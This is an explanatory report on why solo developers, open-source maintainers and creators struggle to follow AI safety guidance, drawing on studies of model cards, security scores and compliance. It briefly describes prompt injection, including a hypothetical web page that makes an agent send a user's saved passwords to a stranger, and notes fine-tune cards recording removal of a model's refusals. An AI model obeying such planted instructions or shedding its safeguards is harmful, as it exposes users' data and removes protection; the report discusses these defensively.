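# Designing AI Safety Guidance That Small Developers, Open-Source Maintainers and Creators Can Follow

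## Who the guidance is for and what following it means

AI safety guidance is advice or rules, whether legally binding or voluntary, on how to build, document, release or use artificial intelligence without causing harm. Laboratories, governments, standards bodies and the websites that host AI models all write it. Much of it is written for people with colleagues who can run the tests, check the legal position and sign off, but many people who publish AI work alone. An under-resourced actor is a person or small group that publishes or uses AI without staff, money or expertise set aside for safety work.

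Three hypothetical people represent this group. A solo developer adapts a language model in her spare time and puts it online. A volunteer maintains an open-source AI agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as reading email or running commands. A creator publishes AI-made images and video. The guidance documents they might turn to are real.

### The solo developer and the model she starts from

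A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model and change it. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others let anyone download it, which makes the model open-weight. (Open-source is the stricter label, since it usually takes in the training code and information about the data as well.)

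*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco. It notes that most closed models reach developers with some safeguards already in place, such as input and output filters. Developers who use open models have to add their own, and the tools for doing so are new, duplicate one another and often do not work together.

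Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. One person with a rented graphics card can often afford it. The solo developer might train a small open-weight model on several thousand cookery questions to produce a fine-tune that answers questions about food. She is then a downstream developer of the base model, and the company that made it is the upstream developer.

She will probably publish on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. François and colleagues cite its count of generative AI model repositories, which rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. In its *Model Cards* documentation, Hugging Face distinguishes four kinds of derived model:

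- a fine-tune;
- an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how the base model behaves;
- a quantized version, which is a compressed copy for weaker hardware;
- a merge, which blends two or more models.

The publisher can name the base model in a metadata field, and the hub then links the two models' pages. People can also merge fine-tunes of fine-tunes, so a popular model can be several modifications removed from the last version that anyone tested for safety.

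Two Hugging Face documents, the *Annotated Model Card Template* and the *Model(s) Release Checklist*, address solo developers directly. The template is about 12,700 characters long, or roughly four printed pages.

### What goes into a model card

A model card is a document that accompanies a model and states what it is, how its makers trained and tested it, and what its uses and limits are. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They had in mind cases such as commercial face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, a fault people discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card is one to two pages long and has nine sections, with test results broken down by groups such as age and sex, and by combinations of groups. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier of toxic comments.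 Each of those models does a single job, and it is much harder to list the ways a general chat model can fail.

On Hugging Face, the model card is the README file in the model's folder. It opens with metadata (language, licence, datasets, base model) for the site's search and filters, followed by text for human readers. The template now has fourteen sections, six of them optional.

| Section | What the author writes there |
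| --- | --- |
| Model details | Who built and funded the model, its type, languages, licence and base model |
| Uses | Intended uses, uses after further training, and foreseeable misuse |
| Bias, risks and limitations | Worse performance for some groups, harms the model might cause, likely technical failures, and what to do about them |
| Training details | A sentence or two on the data; optionally, the procedure |
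| Evaluation | Test data, metrics and results; optionally, a societal impact assessment |
| Environmental impact | Hardware, hours of use, region, carbon emitted |
| Contact | Where to send questions and corrections |
| How to get started | A code snippet that runs the model |
| Six optional sections | Work on the model's internals, technical specifications, citation, glossary, further information, names of the card's authors |

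Hugging Face says that a full card needs input from three roles, though one person may hold more than one. The developer writes the code and runs the training. The project organizer understands the scope of the work and acts as the contact. The "sociotechnic" analyses how technology and society interact, and could be a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist. Hugging Face calls this person necessary for the parts on bias and risk. A solo developer can therefore describe her training run, but may lack the skills to assess harm. The questions most directly about safety (whether the model is safe for children, and whether anyone has tested it for non-consensual intimate imagery or for violence) are in the societal impact assessment, which is optional.

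Hugging Face's release checklist puts more weight on getting a model noticed than on its limitations and biases. These are the last of six items listed for the model card, and they are followed by advice on demos, search tags and sharing links on social media. A button fills the README with the template's headings and placeholders, and Hugging Face also offers an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata. A card can therefore have every heading in place before its owner has thought about what might go wrong.

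### The maintainer and the creator

The obvious starting point for a volunteer maintainer is the *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026) from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It lists 64 requirements at three levels. Level 1 has 24, including multi-factor login for sensitive changes, a licence file, no passwords in the public code, and a guide for reporting defects. The checklist is terse, but the full *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), which adds reasons and recommendations, is about 93,000 characters long.

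OpenSSF assigns projects to levels by size. Level 1 is for everyone, Level 2 for code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, and Level 3 for any code project with a large number of regular users. A tool with only one maintainer can become popular enough for Level 3, but that maintainer cannot meet the level's requirement that a human other than the author approve each change to the main code.

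The 64 requirements also cover open-source software in general, and none of them mentions AI. For risks specific to agents, the maintainer would need something like OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a list of the most critical security risks that the software-security group compiled with more than 100 experts. He could also read the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together and which is at least 28 pages long. Much of it applies to his work. For instance, the agencies warn of an email assistant with permission to write to any inbox, and of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the agent obeys them. But they wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.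 The maintainer can't decide which tasks strangers use his tool for, but he can set its defaults, which determine what the agent may do if the user changes nothing.

The main document for creators is the European Union's voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, dated 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as practical steps towards meeting the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act, which apply from 2 August 2026. Those duties require clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Laws differ in which small actors they exempt.

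If the creator runs her work as a small business in Australia, she could also use *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), from the country's National AI Centre (NAIC). This is the short version, at ten pages, and NAIC condensed ten "guardrails" into six practices to produce it. Its first instruction is to appoint a senior leader as the overall owner of AI governance. The instruction to disclose the use of AI, which fits a person who posts AI-made video, is on page 8.

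### The security poverty line

Computer security faced this problem earlier and uses the term "security poverty line" for the threshold below which an organisation cannot effectively protect itself. SC Media's *Influencer* profile credits Wendy Nather, a former head of security who later advised others in that job, with coining the term in 2011. Nather had worked below that line herself. She told O'Donnell-Welch, in *Q&A*, that she began a job in state government with no budget or staff.

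Besides money, she lists expertise, capability and influence. Expertise means having people who know what to do. Capability means their being able to do it despite the constraints they work under. Influence means having some control over suppliers' security. The people in the three running cases are short of all four to different degrees. The solo developer cannot pay an outside tester, and she may never have learned how to attack her own model to see what it reveals. The maintainer may know that a second reviewer would help but have nobody to ask. The creator can label a video, but she cannot make a social media site keep the label when it processes the upload. None of them can make the company behind a base model change it.

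This is why free tools and more reminders help less than one might hope. In a conference keynote summarised by Jisc, the British education technology body, Nather argued that most current guidance suits organisations above the line. Open-source security software still costs money when an organisation has to pay skilled people to install and run it. When a survey asked security experts for the minimum set of tools, their lists ranged from four items to thirty-one. If experts disagree this much, a beginner can hardly know when she has done enough. Nather criticises "scanning and scolding", or finding fault with weak organisations without asking what keeps them from doing better. Her account rests on experience, and nobody has measured where the line lies, but it makes "under-resourced" a more exact word than "poor" or "small".

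### From hearing of guidance to preventing harm

When people say that developers "follow" guidance, they may mean any of five things:

1. Hearing of it: the person knows the document exists.
2. Trying it: she opens it and starts on what it asks for.
3. Completing it: she can truthfully tick every item.
4. Completing it well: what she wrote or did is accurate, specific and kept up to date.
5. Preventing harm: somebody escapes an injury, a theft or a deception because she did it.

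Level 1 of the OpenSSF checklist requires a project's documentation to contain security contacts, but a maintainer can meet this requirement without protecting users. He might open a mailbox for security reports, put the address in his README and honestly tick the item, then later stop checking the mailbox. Suppose a researcher then finds that a specially written web page can make his agent send a user's saved passwords to a stranger. She writes to the address, hears nothing for three months and publishes her finding, which thieves read before he does. The checklist doesn't require a response deadline or a private channel for reports until Level 2.

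If he had completed the item well, with a mailbox he read every week, his users would have had a much better chance of staying safe. They could still have been harmed if a thief had found the flaw first or if they had ignored the update.

Uptake is the share of the intended audience that does what the guidance asks. Protective effect is the harm prevented as a result. Paper compliance is meeting the form of a requirement without achieving its purpose, such as listing a contact mailbox that nobody checks.

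Outsiders can see whether a project has completed the steps in its guidance far more easily than they can see what those steps achieved. One open-source AI assistant's entry on OpenSSF's badge site lists 21 of 21 Level 3 controls as met, with notes on the settings behind them. The entry reflects careful work on the project's code and release process, but it doesn't show whether anyone's data is safer. Model cards have the same weakness. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) repeats Mitchell and colleagues' own caveat that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its author's honesty. Honest authors can also be vague. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely discussed them in depth.

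### Why people comply

In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) studied Danish farmers to test an explanation of why people comply with rules. In outline, people comply when they know the rule, are able to follow it, and have a motive. The motive can be calculated (compliance costs less than the likely penalty, or is more profitable), moral (they feel they ought to) or social (they want the good opinion of others).

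Awareness of the rules played a critical role in compliance. Moral and social motives mattered as much as calculated ones. A formal inspection style helped up to a point, but coercion by inspectors could backfire. A later paper on the same farmers, *Information, interesser og miljøregulering* (Winter and May, 2002), found that supplying information contributed to compliance but had limited influence.

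Winter and May treated these as factors that each make compliance more likely. Reading them as a chain, in which any missing link prevents compliance, simplifies their result. The farmers in the study also faced binding rules and inspectors, whereas nobody inspects a solo developer's model card. Her calculated motive is probably weaker than theirs, and more depends on her conscience and on what other developers think of her. The study is about compliance, so it doesn't show whether following a rule protects anyone.

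Each of the four rival explanations for why so much AI guidance goes unused points to a different gap. If following the guidance takes too much time, money or skill, developers lack the ability to follow it, even though they know what to do and would do it. If ignoring it is a reasonable choice, they lack the calculated motive, because they could do the work but would get too little back for it. If they do not think the guidance applies to them, they lack awareness in a particular sense, because they may have heard of the rule without recognising that it is meant for them. And if platforms and upstream developers should do the work, individual developers lack ability in a way that no amount of help to them would fix, because the hub or the maker of the base model has the power to prevent the harm.

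## How much of the guidance gets followed

Model cards are the easiest part of the guidance to check because they are public and always in the same place. Researchers can download tens of thousands of them and use a program to look for the expected sections, as several teams have done since 2022. Maintainers' security practices are also partly visible in public code, though few studies separate small projects from large ones. It is much harder to measure how many creators follow the guidance.

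### Model cards in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. (The paper's text gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts.) Models with cards made up 90.5% of all downloads, so a person who downloaded a model would usually find a card with it. The site has since grown about forty-fold, but later counts show much the same pattern.

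Measured by publisher, though, uptake was about 31%. Of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded models, 6,392 had at least one model with a card.

The researchers then had a program search each card for keywords associated with the standard sections, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
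| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about training their models. Sections are rarer when counted across all models rather than only those with cards, and only about 7% of the 74,970 models had a limitations section. Cards for the top 100 models were also longer, averaging 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

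Even among cards with a section on uses, only 8.1% covered malicious or unsuitable uses. Disclaimers (for example, that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool) appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections overall, but in 89.2% of those in the top 100. The share of cards with a training section rose over time, while the shares with most other sections fell.

Environmental impact was an exception to that decline because training tools supplied most of the sections. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 (84.8%) had text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. That leaves 97 of 32,111 cards, or 0.3%, where a person had apparently written the section. The tools' figures may well be more accurate than a developer's own estimate, but the people behind those 542 cards got them by choosing a training tool rather than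 by deciding to follow guidance.

### Whether a better card brings more users

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads, which a solo developer might want to know before writing one. They chose 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote a detailed card for each model. On average, a card took 40 minutes to write and was just under 600 words long. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control, they tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

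In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday, which fell in the larger batch's follow-up period, may have hidden an effect. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The smaller batch also had so few models that a few of them could have moved its average considerably.

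I would put it this way if forced to bet on behalf of the developer: a better card probably helps a little. But

 the models already had many users, so the result says little about a new upload that nobody has found yet. The writer was also an expert, and a first-time author would probably need longer than 40 minutes. And the experiment measured downloads only. Nobody checked whether the people who downloaded the models used them any more safely.

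### More cards, many of them written by software

The share of models with a card has risen since 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models, and a count of three million models in September 2026 found cards for 66.4%. The median card in the 2025 data had 238 words, about half a page.

Models like the solo developer's cookery fine-tune look good on this measure. Almost every model with a recorded parent or offspring had a card, although some cards were only a few characters long. But the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the derived model's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges or compressed copies, so Laufer and colleagues suspect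 that they come from the software packages people use for fine-tuning. The cookery developer could easily end up with a card written entirely by her training software.

The same data offer some evidence of how people treat binding terms. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, the licence changed in 15% of cases, mostly to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include the agreement. When people changed that licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues read this as a sign that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Some publishers may also have picked a familiar licence without reading the original, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

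### The most-downloaded models and the rest

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hub as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 85.0% had an explicit licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses that the publisher forbids. The researchers did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would have raised the share to about 40%.

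To measure depth, Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords. Information security came up for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and harmful bias for 183. The counts varied mainly by developer. Meta's and Google's model cards had many such keywords and Qwen's had few, while the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. They also criticize many safety sections for consisting of broad disclaimers that don't describe how the model was tested or how it failed.

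This seems to conflict with a larger study. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 collected on 28 February 2026. The top 10% by downloads had cards with a median of 451 words, while the bottom 80% had a median of 234. Both results can be right, because Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 models, all of them very popular, and counted safety keywords rather than words. The difference in card length is also smaller than the medians suggest. A randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time. Popular models also more often come with papers, code links and examples, so the study cannot show that longer cards made them popular.

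Beyond the most popular models on the hub, safety information quickly becomes scarce. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used an OWASP tool to build a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a product, from each model's card and metadata. The tool found a licence for 73.14% of the models, training or reference datasets for 39.35%, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It filled in a description for almost every model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

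Models with one kind of documentation tended to have other kinds too. The tool found documented limitations for 49% of models that had both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, compared with 7% of models that had neither. Among the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper, it found limitations for 2.87% and a safety-risk assessment for 1.33%.

The figure closest to the solo developer's case comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). To find models for an experiment, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters built on four small base models in January 2026. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check what each of those cards documented. The task was documented in 1,067 cards, the training method in 1,060, the dataset in 362, and anything related to safety in 147, or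 5.5% of the original 2,688. For fine-tunes of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share documenting anything related to safety was 9.7%.

Even 5.5% may be too high. The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and no person checked all its answers. In their list of models chosen for the experiment, Han and Takahashi treated a developer's note about removing the model's refusals as a safety note. Some of the 147 cards may therefore document the removal of a safeguard.

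### Why the percentages differ so much

Set side by side, the results look almost contradictory.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keyword search for sections | 17.4% have a limitations section |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Keyword search | 75.2% have safety-specific fields |
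| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Automatic extraction into fixed fields | 16.74% have limitations, 9.76% a safety-risk assessment |
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 small fine-tunes and adapters, January 2026 | Keyword filter, then a language model as judge | 5.5% document something about safety |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | Three grades of detail for each topic | About 65% mention safety evaluation |

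Much of the spread comes from which models the researchers studied. Popular models come largely from companies with staff to document them, and popular datasets are also better documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) studied 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of the 100 most-downloaded dataset cards, 86.0% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Popular models are also more likely to have licences. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Pepe and colleagues found licences for 32% of 159,000 models in a 2024 study. The share was 73% for models with over 100 downloads and 85% for the top 500 in the newer data, though part of that difference may be change over time.

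The measured rates also depend on the method. A keyword search can miss a section with an unusual title, and *AI Transparency Atlas* found 97 different section names for usage information alone. Extraction tools also miss information. The OWASP tool recorded neither an intended use nor training information for any of the 97,940 models. Since Liang and colleagues had found a training section in nearly three quarters of cards, those zeros probably reflect the tool's limitations more than developers' omissions.

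Yang and colleagues found that 58.2% of datasets had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any content. Even in the 100 most-downloaded dataset cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

Suppose the only sentence about safety on the cookery developer's card is "This model may produce harmful content." A keyword search could well count the card as addressing safety. A grader using the Atlas scale would mark the topic as mentioned but not detailed. A parent couldn't learn from that sentence whether the model will tell a child that raw kidney beans are safe to eat.

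The Atlas project also scored 50 models from companies and laboratories, using three language models that voted on how complete the public documentation was. Large laboratories such as Anthropic and Microsoft reached about 80%, and smaller providers between 40% and 65%. Even among these models, the gaps were widest on safety. Together they lost 148 of a possible 200 points for documentation of deceptive behaviour and 116 of 200 for child safety tests. The scores reward detail, but the language models did not check whether the details were true. None of the other counts compared model cards with how the models behave.

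About two thirds of models on Hugging Face have a model card, and nearly all of the most popular ones do. Automated checks find any information on limitations or safety for only roughly one in twenty to one in six ordinary models. Detailed information is rarer, and nobody has measured how much of it is accurate.

Counting models this way overstates how many people lack information, because most models have hardly any users. When Wu and colleagues filtered their data, only 7% of the 967,002 older models above a minimum size had two or more likes. A missing limitations section also matters less for a compressed copy that links to a thorough original card than for a fine-tune, because the new training may have changed how the model behaves.

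### Security practices among maintainers

For open-source maintainers, the closest equivalent to counting model cards is running Scorecard, a free OpenSSF program that checks a code repository for 18 security practices. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into a weighted average. Scorecard is separate from the 64-item OpenSSF checklist, and none of the studies here measured how many small AI projects meet that checklist.

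Scores tend to be low. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 2.9 out of 10 for 5,937 repositories of research software, which scientists often write alongside their main work. Projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a well-established open-source organisation, had a median of 3.9. So even projects backed by an institution either skip many of the practices or follow them in ways the scoring doesn't detect.

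Adherence varied widely between practices in the 3,248 repositories that *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) covers. 91.8% got full marks for keeping compiled program files out of their source code, which requires nothing unusual of a maintainer. Only 27% blocked branch deletion and force-pushes, which overwrite a project's history. To block them, a maintainer has to find a setting and change it.

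Some projects may no longer have a maintainer to read the guidance. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis of PyPI, the main site for Python packages, in which 75.9% of packages scored 0 for active maintenance. Scorecard bases this score on recent code changes and replies to issues, so a small tool that needs no changes can also score 0.

Repositories that follow one good practice seem more likely to follow others, as with model cards. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) compares 302 repositories that had a security policy with 376 that did not, though these group sizes don't show how common policies are. Those with a policy scored significantly higher on eight of ten practices. This is probably because maintainers who already care about security, or have time for it, are more likely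 to write a policy, not because writing one leads them to adopt the other practices.

Scorecard's numbers need the same caution as keyword counts. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) collected scores for 146,951 repositories behind packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript code. For 97.7% of them, Scorecard could not determine whether the maintainers signed their releases, a way of proving that a file is genuine. Scorecard checks GitHub for releases, but earlier research had found that maintainers mostly publish through package sites. Even so, repositories with higher total scores tended to have fewer known vulnerabilities. A smaller study of 2,422 packages had found the opposite, which Zahan and Williams attributed to its size and to incomplete vulnerability data.

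*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) has the closest data on volunteers who maintain AI agents. It is a census of servers, which are programs that give agents access to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The public registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353. In 9.57% of them, the scanner flagged code that appeared to accept network connections without checking who was connecting. Kraishan reviewed 42 of these cases by hand and confirmed 30, which suggests the true figure is at least about 7%.

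The other 90% of maintainers had not necessarily followed security advice. Many of these servers may run only on the user's own computer, where the problem does not arise, and just 36% of the registry's version records list a remote address. Servers with more GitHub stars were only slightly less likely to have a serious finding. Kraishan's count of weaknesses cannot show who read the guidance, who tried to follow it, or who was never at risk.

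### Labels on AI-made content

These counts of models and code cannot reliably be used to estimate how often creators label AI-made images and video. That rate is also harder to measure. Researchers can count missing model cards because Hugging Face lists every public model, whether or not it has a card, but an unlabelled AI video looks like any other post. To estimate the labelling rate, researchers would need detection software, which misses some AI-made content and wrongly flags some that is not, or a survey, in which creators may overstate how often they label their work.

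The researcher would also have to separate labels that creators added from those that an editing tool or platform added, as with the tool-written carbon figures in model cards. If a site had removed a creator's label, she would appear never to have added one. The EU's duties do not cover every AI-made post, so a useful rate would have to exclude posts that need no label.

A platform's own total of labelled posts does not show how often creators follow the guidance unless the number of posts that should have been labelled is also known. Suppose a video site reports a million videos with an AI label. If creators uploaded 1.2 million videos that should have had one, 83% of those are labelled, but if they uploaded ten million, the share is 10%.

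## The view that following the guidance costs too much

The simplest explanation for missing safety sections and low security scores is that the people responsible lack time, money or training. If so, the remedy is to provide shorter documents, ready-made tests, free expert help or payment for their hours.

### The same task on different budgets

Suppose a piece of guidance takes 40 hours a year to follow, including the reading. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so a one-person business spends 2% of its working time on the guidance. A firm with 100 employees has 200,000 working hours, and the same task takes 0.02% of them. In general, the burden as a share of working time is F / (n × h), where F is the hours the task takes, n is the number of people and h is the hours each person works in a year.

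Volunteers also have few hours to spare. A maintainer who spends five hours a week on a project has 260 hours a year. If following the guidance takes 40 of them, that is about 15% of the total, or eight weeks in which the maintainer fixes no bugs and answers no users.

This assumes the task is the same size for everyone, which is only partly true. Working out what a rule means takes about as long for one model as for fifty, but a firm has to document and test each model separately. If the 100-person firm publishes 20 models a year and spends 40 hours on each, it uses 800 hours, or 0.4% of its working time, which is still a fifth of the solo developer's share. The firm can also give all 20 models to one specialist, who gets faster with practice.

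If costs work this way, smaller firms are likely to comply less. A review by the UK's Food Standards Agency found this tendency in food safety and other areas of enforcement, although size alone did not always predict compliance.

### What small firms could not afford

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who used machine learning or directed its use. Most worked at startups. The rest included people from two publicly listed companies, a city government and an investment firm. Seven were in the lowest of four resource bands, which generally meant fewer than 15 employees.

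One of these seven ran engineering at a pet-care startup that trained a model on videos of dogs. When a team trains the same model several times on the same data, each copy has different faults, so large technology companies often train several and release the best. Among the interviewees' companies, only the most technology-focused one did this, and the pet-care startup could not afford to. Its model got worse in unpredictable ways when the team retrained it on new videos, so the team held back more varied data until users' needs made it necessary. The product was still in beta, but Hopkins and Booth warn that in a released product this kind of caution can prolong a model's biases.

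The same startup kept a copy of every version of its models and data, which helps a team trace when a fault appeared. It could pay for the storage only because Google had awarded it cloud credits. A language-learning startup said it was "too early" to invest in such records. A shopping company kept to a small set of familiar brands because cleaning up other brands' data cost too much.

The best-resourced company in the study spent more than six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If that means one engineer's time, it was roughly half a percent of a year's work for a company with about a hundred engineers, but it would take up half a solo developer's year. The interviewee also said the work had greatly improved how the company handled data, a benefit that a developer with one small dataset might not get.

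Nearly every organisation worried about releasing a biased model, yet none of the interviewees had an effective way to evaluate fairness. This is good evidence for the cost explanation, because they wanted to address the problem but couldn't. But the best-funded companies had no effective method either, so money had not solved the problem for them. The price of testing also doesn't explain why five of the 17 expressed little concern about the wider effects of their work. One, at a healthcare startup, called the risk low because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60.

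The interviews also predate the open-weight language models that many small developers now start from. The cookery developer from the earlier example could probably afford to fine-tune her model three times and keep the best version, but she would still need to know how to tell which one was best.

### Expertise is short in large companies too

The broadest evidence on expertise comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In these studies, researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people who build AI in companies.

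In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before a researcher asked. Since 2023, more of them have described testing regularly for fairness and adapting public toolkits to their own products. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. The 26 practitioners whom one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

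Yet in more than 120 of the papers, researchers found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. In one study from 2022, participants tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting the column that recorded sex, although other information, such as job history, can still reveal it. In another, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The toolkit had made testing easy, but these practitioners complied only on paper.

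More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. At least 80 of the 161 papers must report both problems, so a count of papers cannot show which one matters more. The methods used cannot show this either, because most of the evidence is what practitioners said was stopping them. Interviews were by far the most common method, and only two papers used controlled experiments.

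Startups had more trouble than large technology companies finding support for the work. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues describe, people in small businesses and startups accepted that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive and the pace of development left little room for it. The reviewers consider it an open question how a startup could assign lasting responsibility for such work.

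Volunteers and hobbyists hardly appear in this evidence, because Deng and colleagues included only studies of industry. This matters most for claims about time. An engineer at a company may have no time for safety tests because a manager has set the launch date. The cookery developer sets her own date, so a lack of management support doesn't affect her. The shortage of expertise probably applies to volunteers and hobbyists too. If people whose job is to test for fairness misread the results, someone doing it alone for the first time is unlikely to do better.

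### What maintainers have to give

Surveys of open-source maintainers fill part of the gap, though they cover software in general. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. The "still" refers to an earlier survey of over 300. Security Magazine's *Over half of maintainers unaware of new security standards initiatives* reported that 60% of respondents to that earlier survey called themselves unpaid hobbyists and 13% earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects.

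Maintainers who are paid more tend to work more hours. Tidelift's *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source* reports that, in an earlier survey, 81% of professional maintainers spent more than 20 hours a week on maintenance, compared with 27% of semi-professionals. About half of the semi-professionals spent more than ten hours. The 2024 survey also covered how maintainers used their time, and its finding is the title of Tidelift's *Paid maintainers do more maintenance and documentation work than unpaid maintainers*.

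This fits the cost explanation, since paid maintainers can spend the working day on tasks that hobbyists would have to do at night. But the long hours could also lead to the pay, because maintainers who already work long hours on a popular project are more likely to find someone to pay them. Tidelift also had an interest in the result, since its business was paying maintainers.

An extra checklist may reach people who are close to quitting. In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 51% of maintainers cited lost interest as a reason for quitting or considering it, 44% cited burnout, 38% too little pay and 36% the time it took. The share citing time had fallen from 44% in the previous survey, while the share citing pay had risen from 32%. More money would help some of these people, but whether it would restore anyone's interest is less clear.

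### Guidance written for a different workplace

The second half of the argument is that the people who write the guidance add to the cost of following it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites earlier work showing that writers of guidance often get little input from commercial developers, and that some publish behind a paywall. Developers in several studies had trouble applying such guidance to their own projects. In more than 100 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found tools and guidelines too abstract for everyday use. Only 19 of the 161 proposed something tailored to a particular application, field or stage of development.

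Kallina and colleagues studied the common advice to involve the people a system will affect. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. When asked who decides which people to involve, 44% of respondents named the developer team, 14% an ethics owner and 9% a user researcher. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public.

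For the cookery model, following the advice might mean talking to parents and people with food allergies before training begins. A company with a research team already has ways to recruit and pay such people, but the developer would have to find them herself, work out what to ask, and decide what to do if they disagreed. The length of the guidance doesn't reflect the time this would take.

Other steps assume colleagues. NAIC's first instruction is to appoint a senior leader for AI governance. A solo business owner can do this in a few seconds by appointing herself, but it changes nothing. Better wording would fix this problem. OpenSSF's requirement of a second human reviewer is harder to fix, because a lone maintainer cannot meet it without another person, however many hours he works. F / (n × h) therefore understates his difficulty.

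Poor fit doesn't fully explain the lack of consultation. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw a possible conflict between their organisation's commercial interests and what it might learn from the people affected. Some companies may avoid consulting the public because they don't want to hear its views.

### When lack of time means low priority

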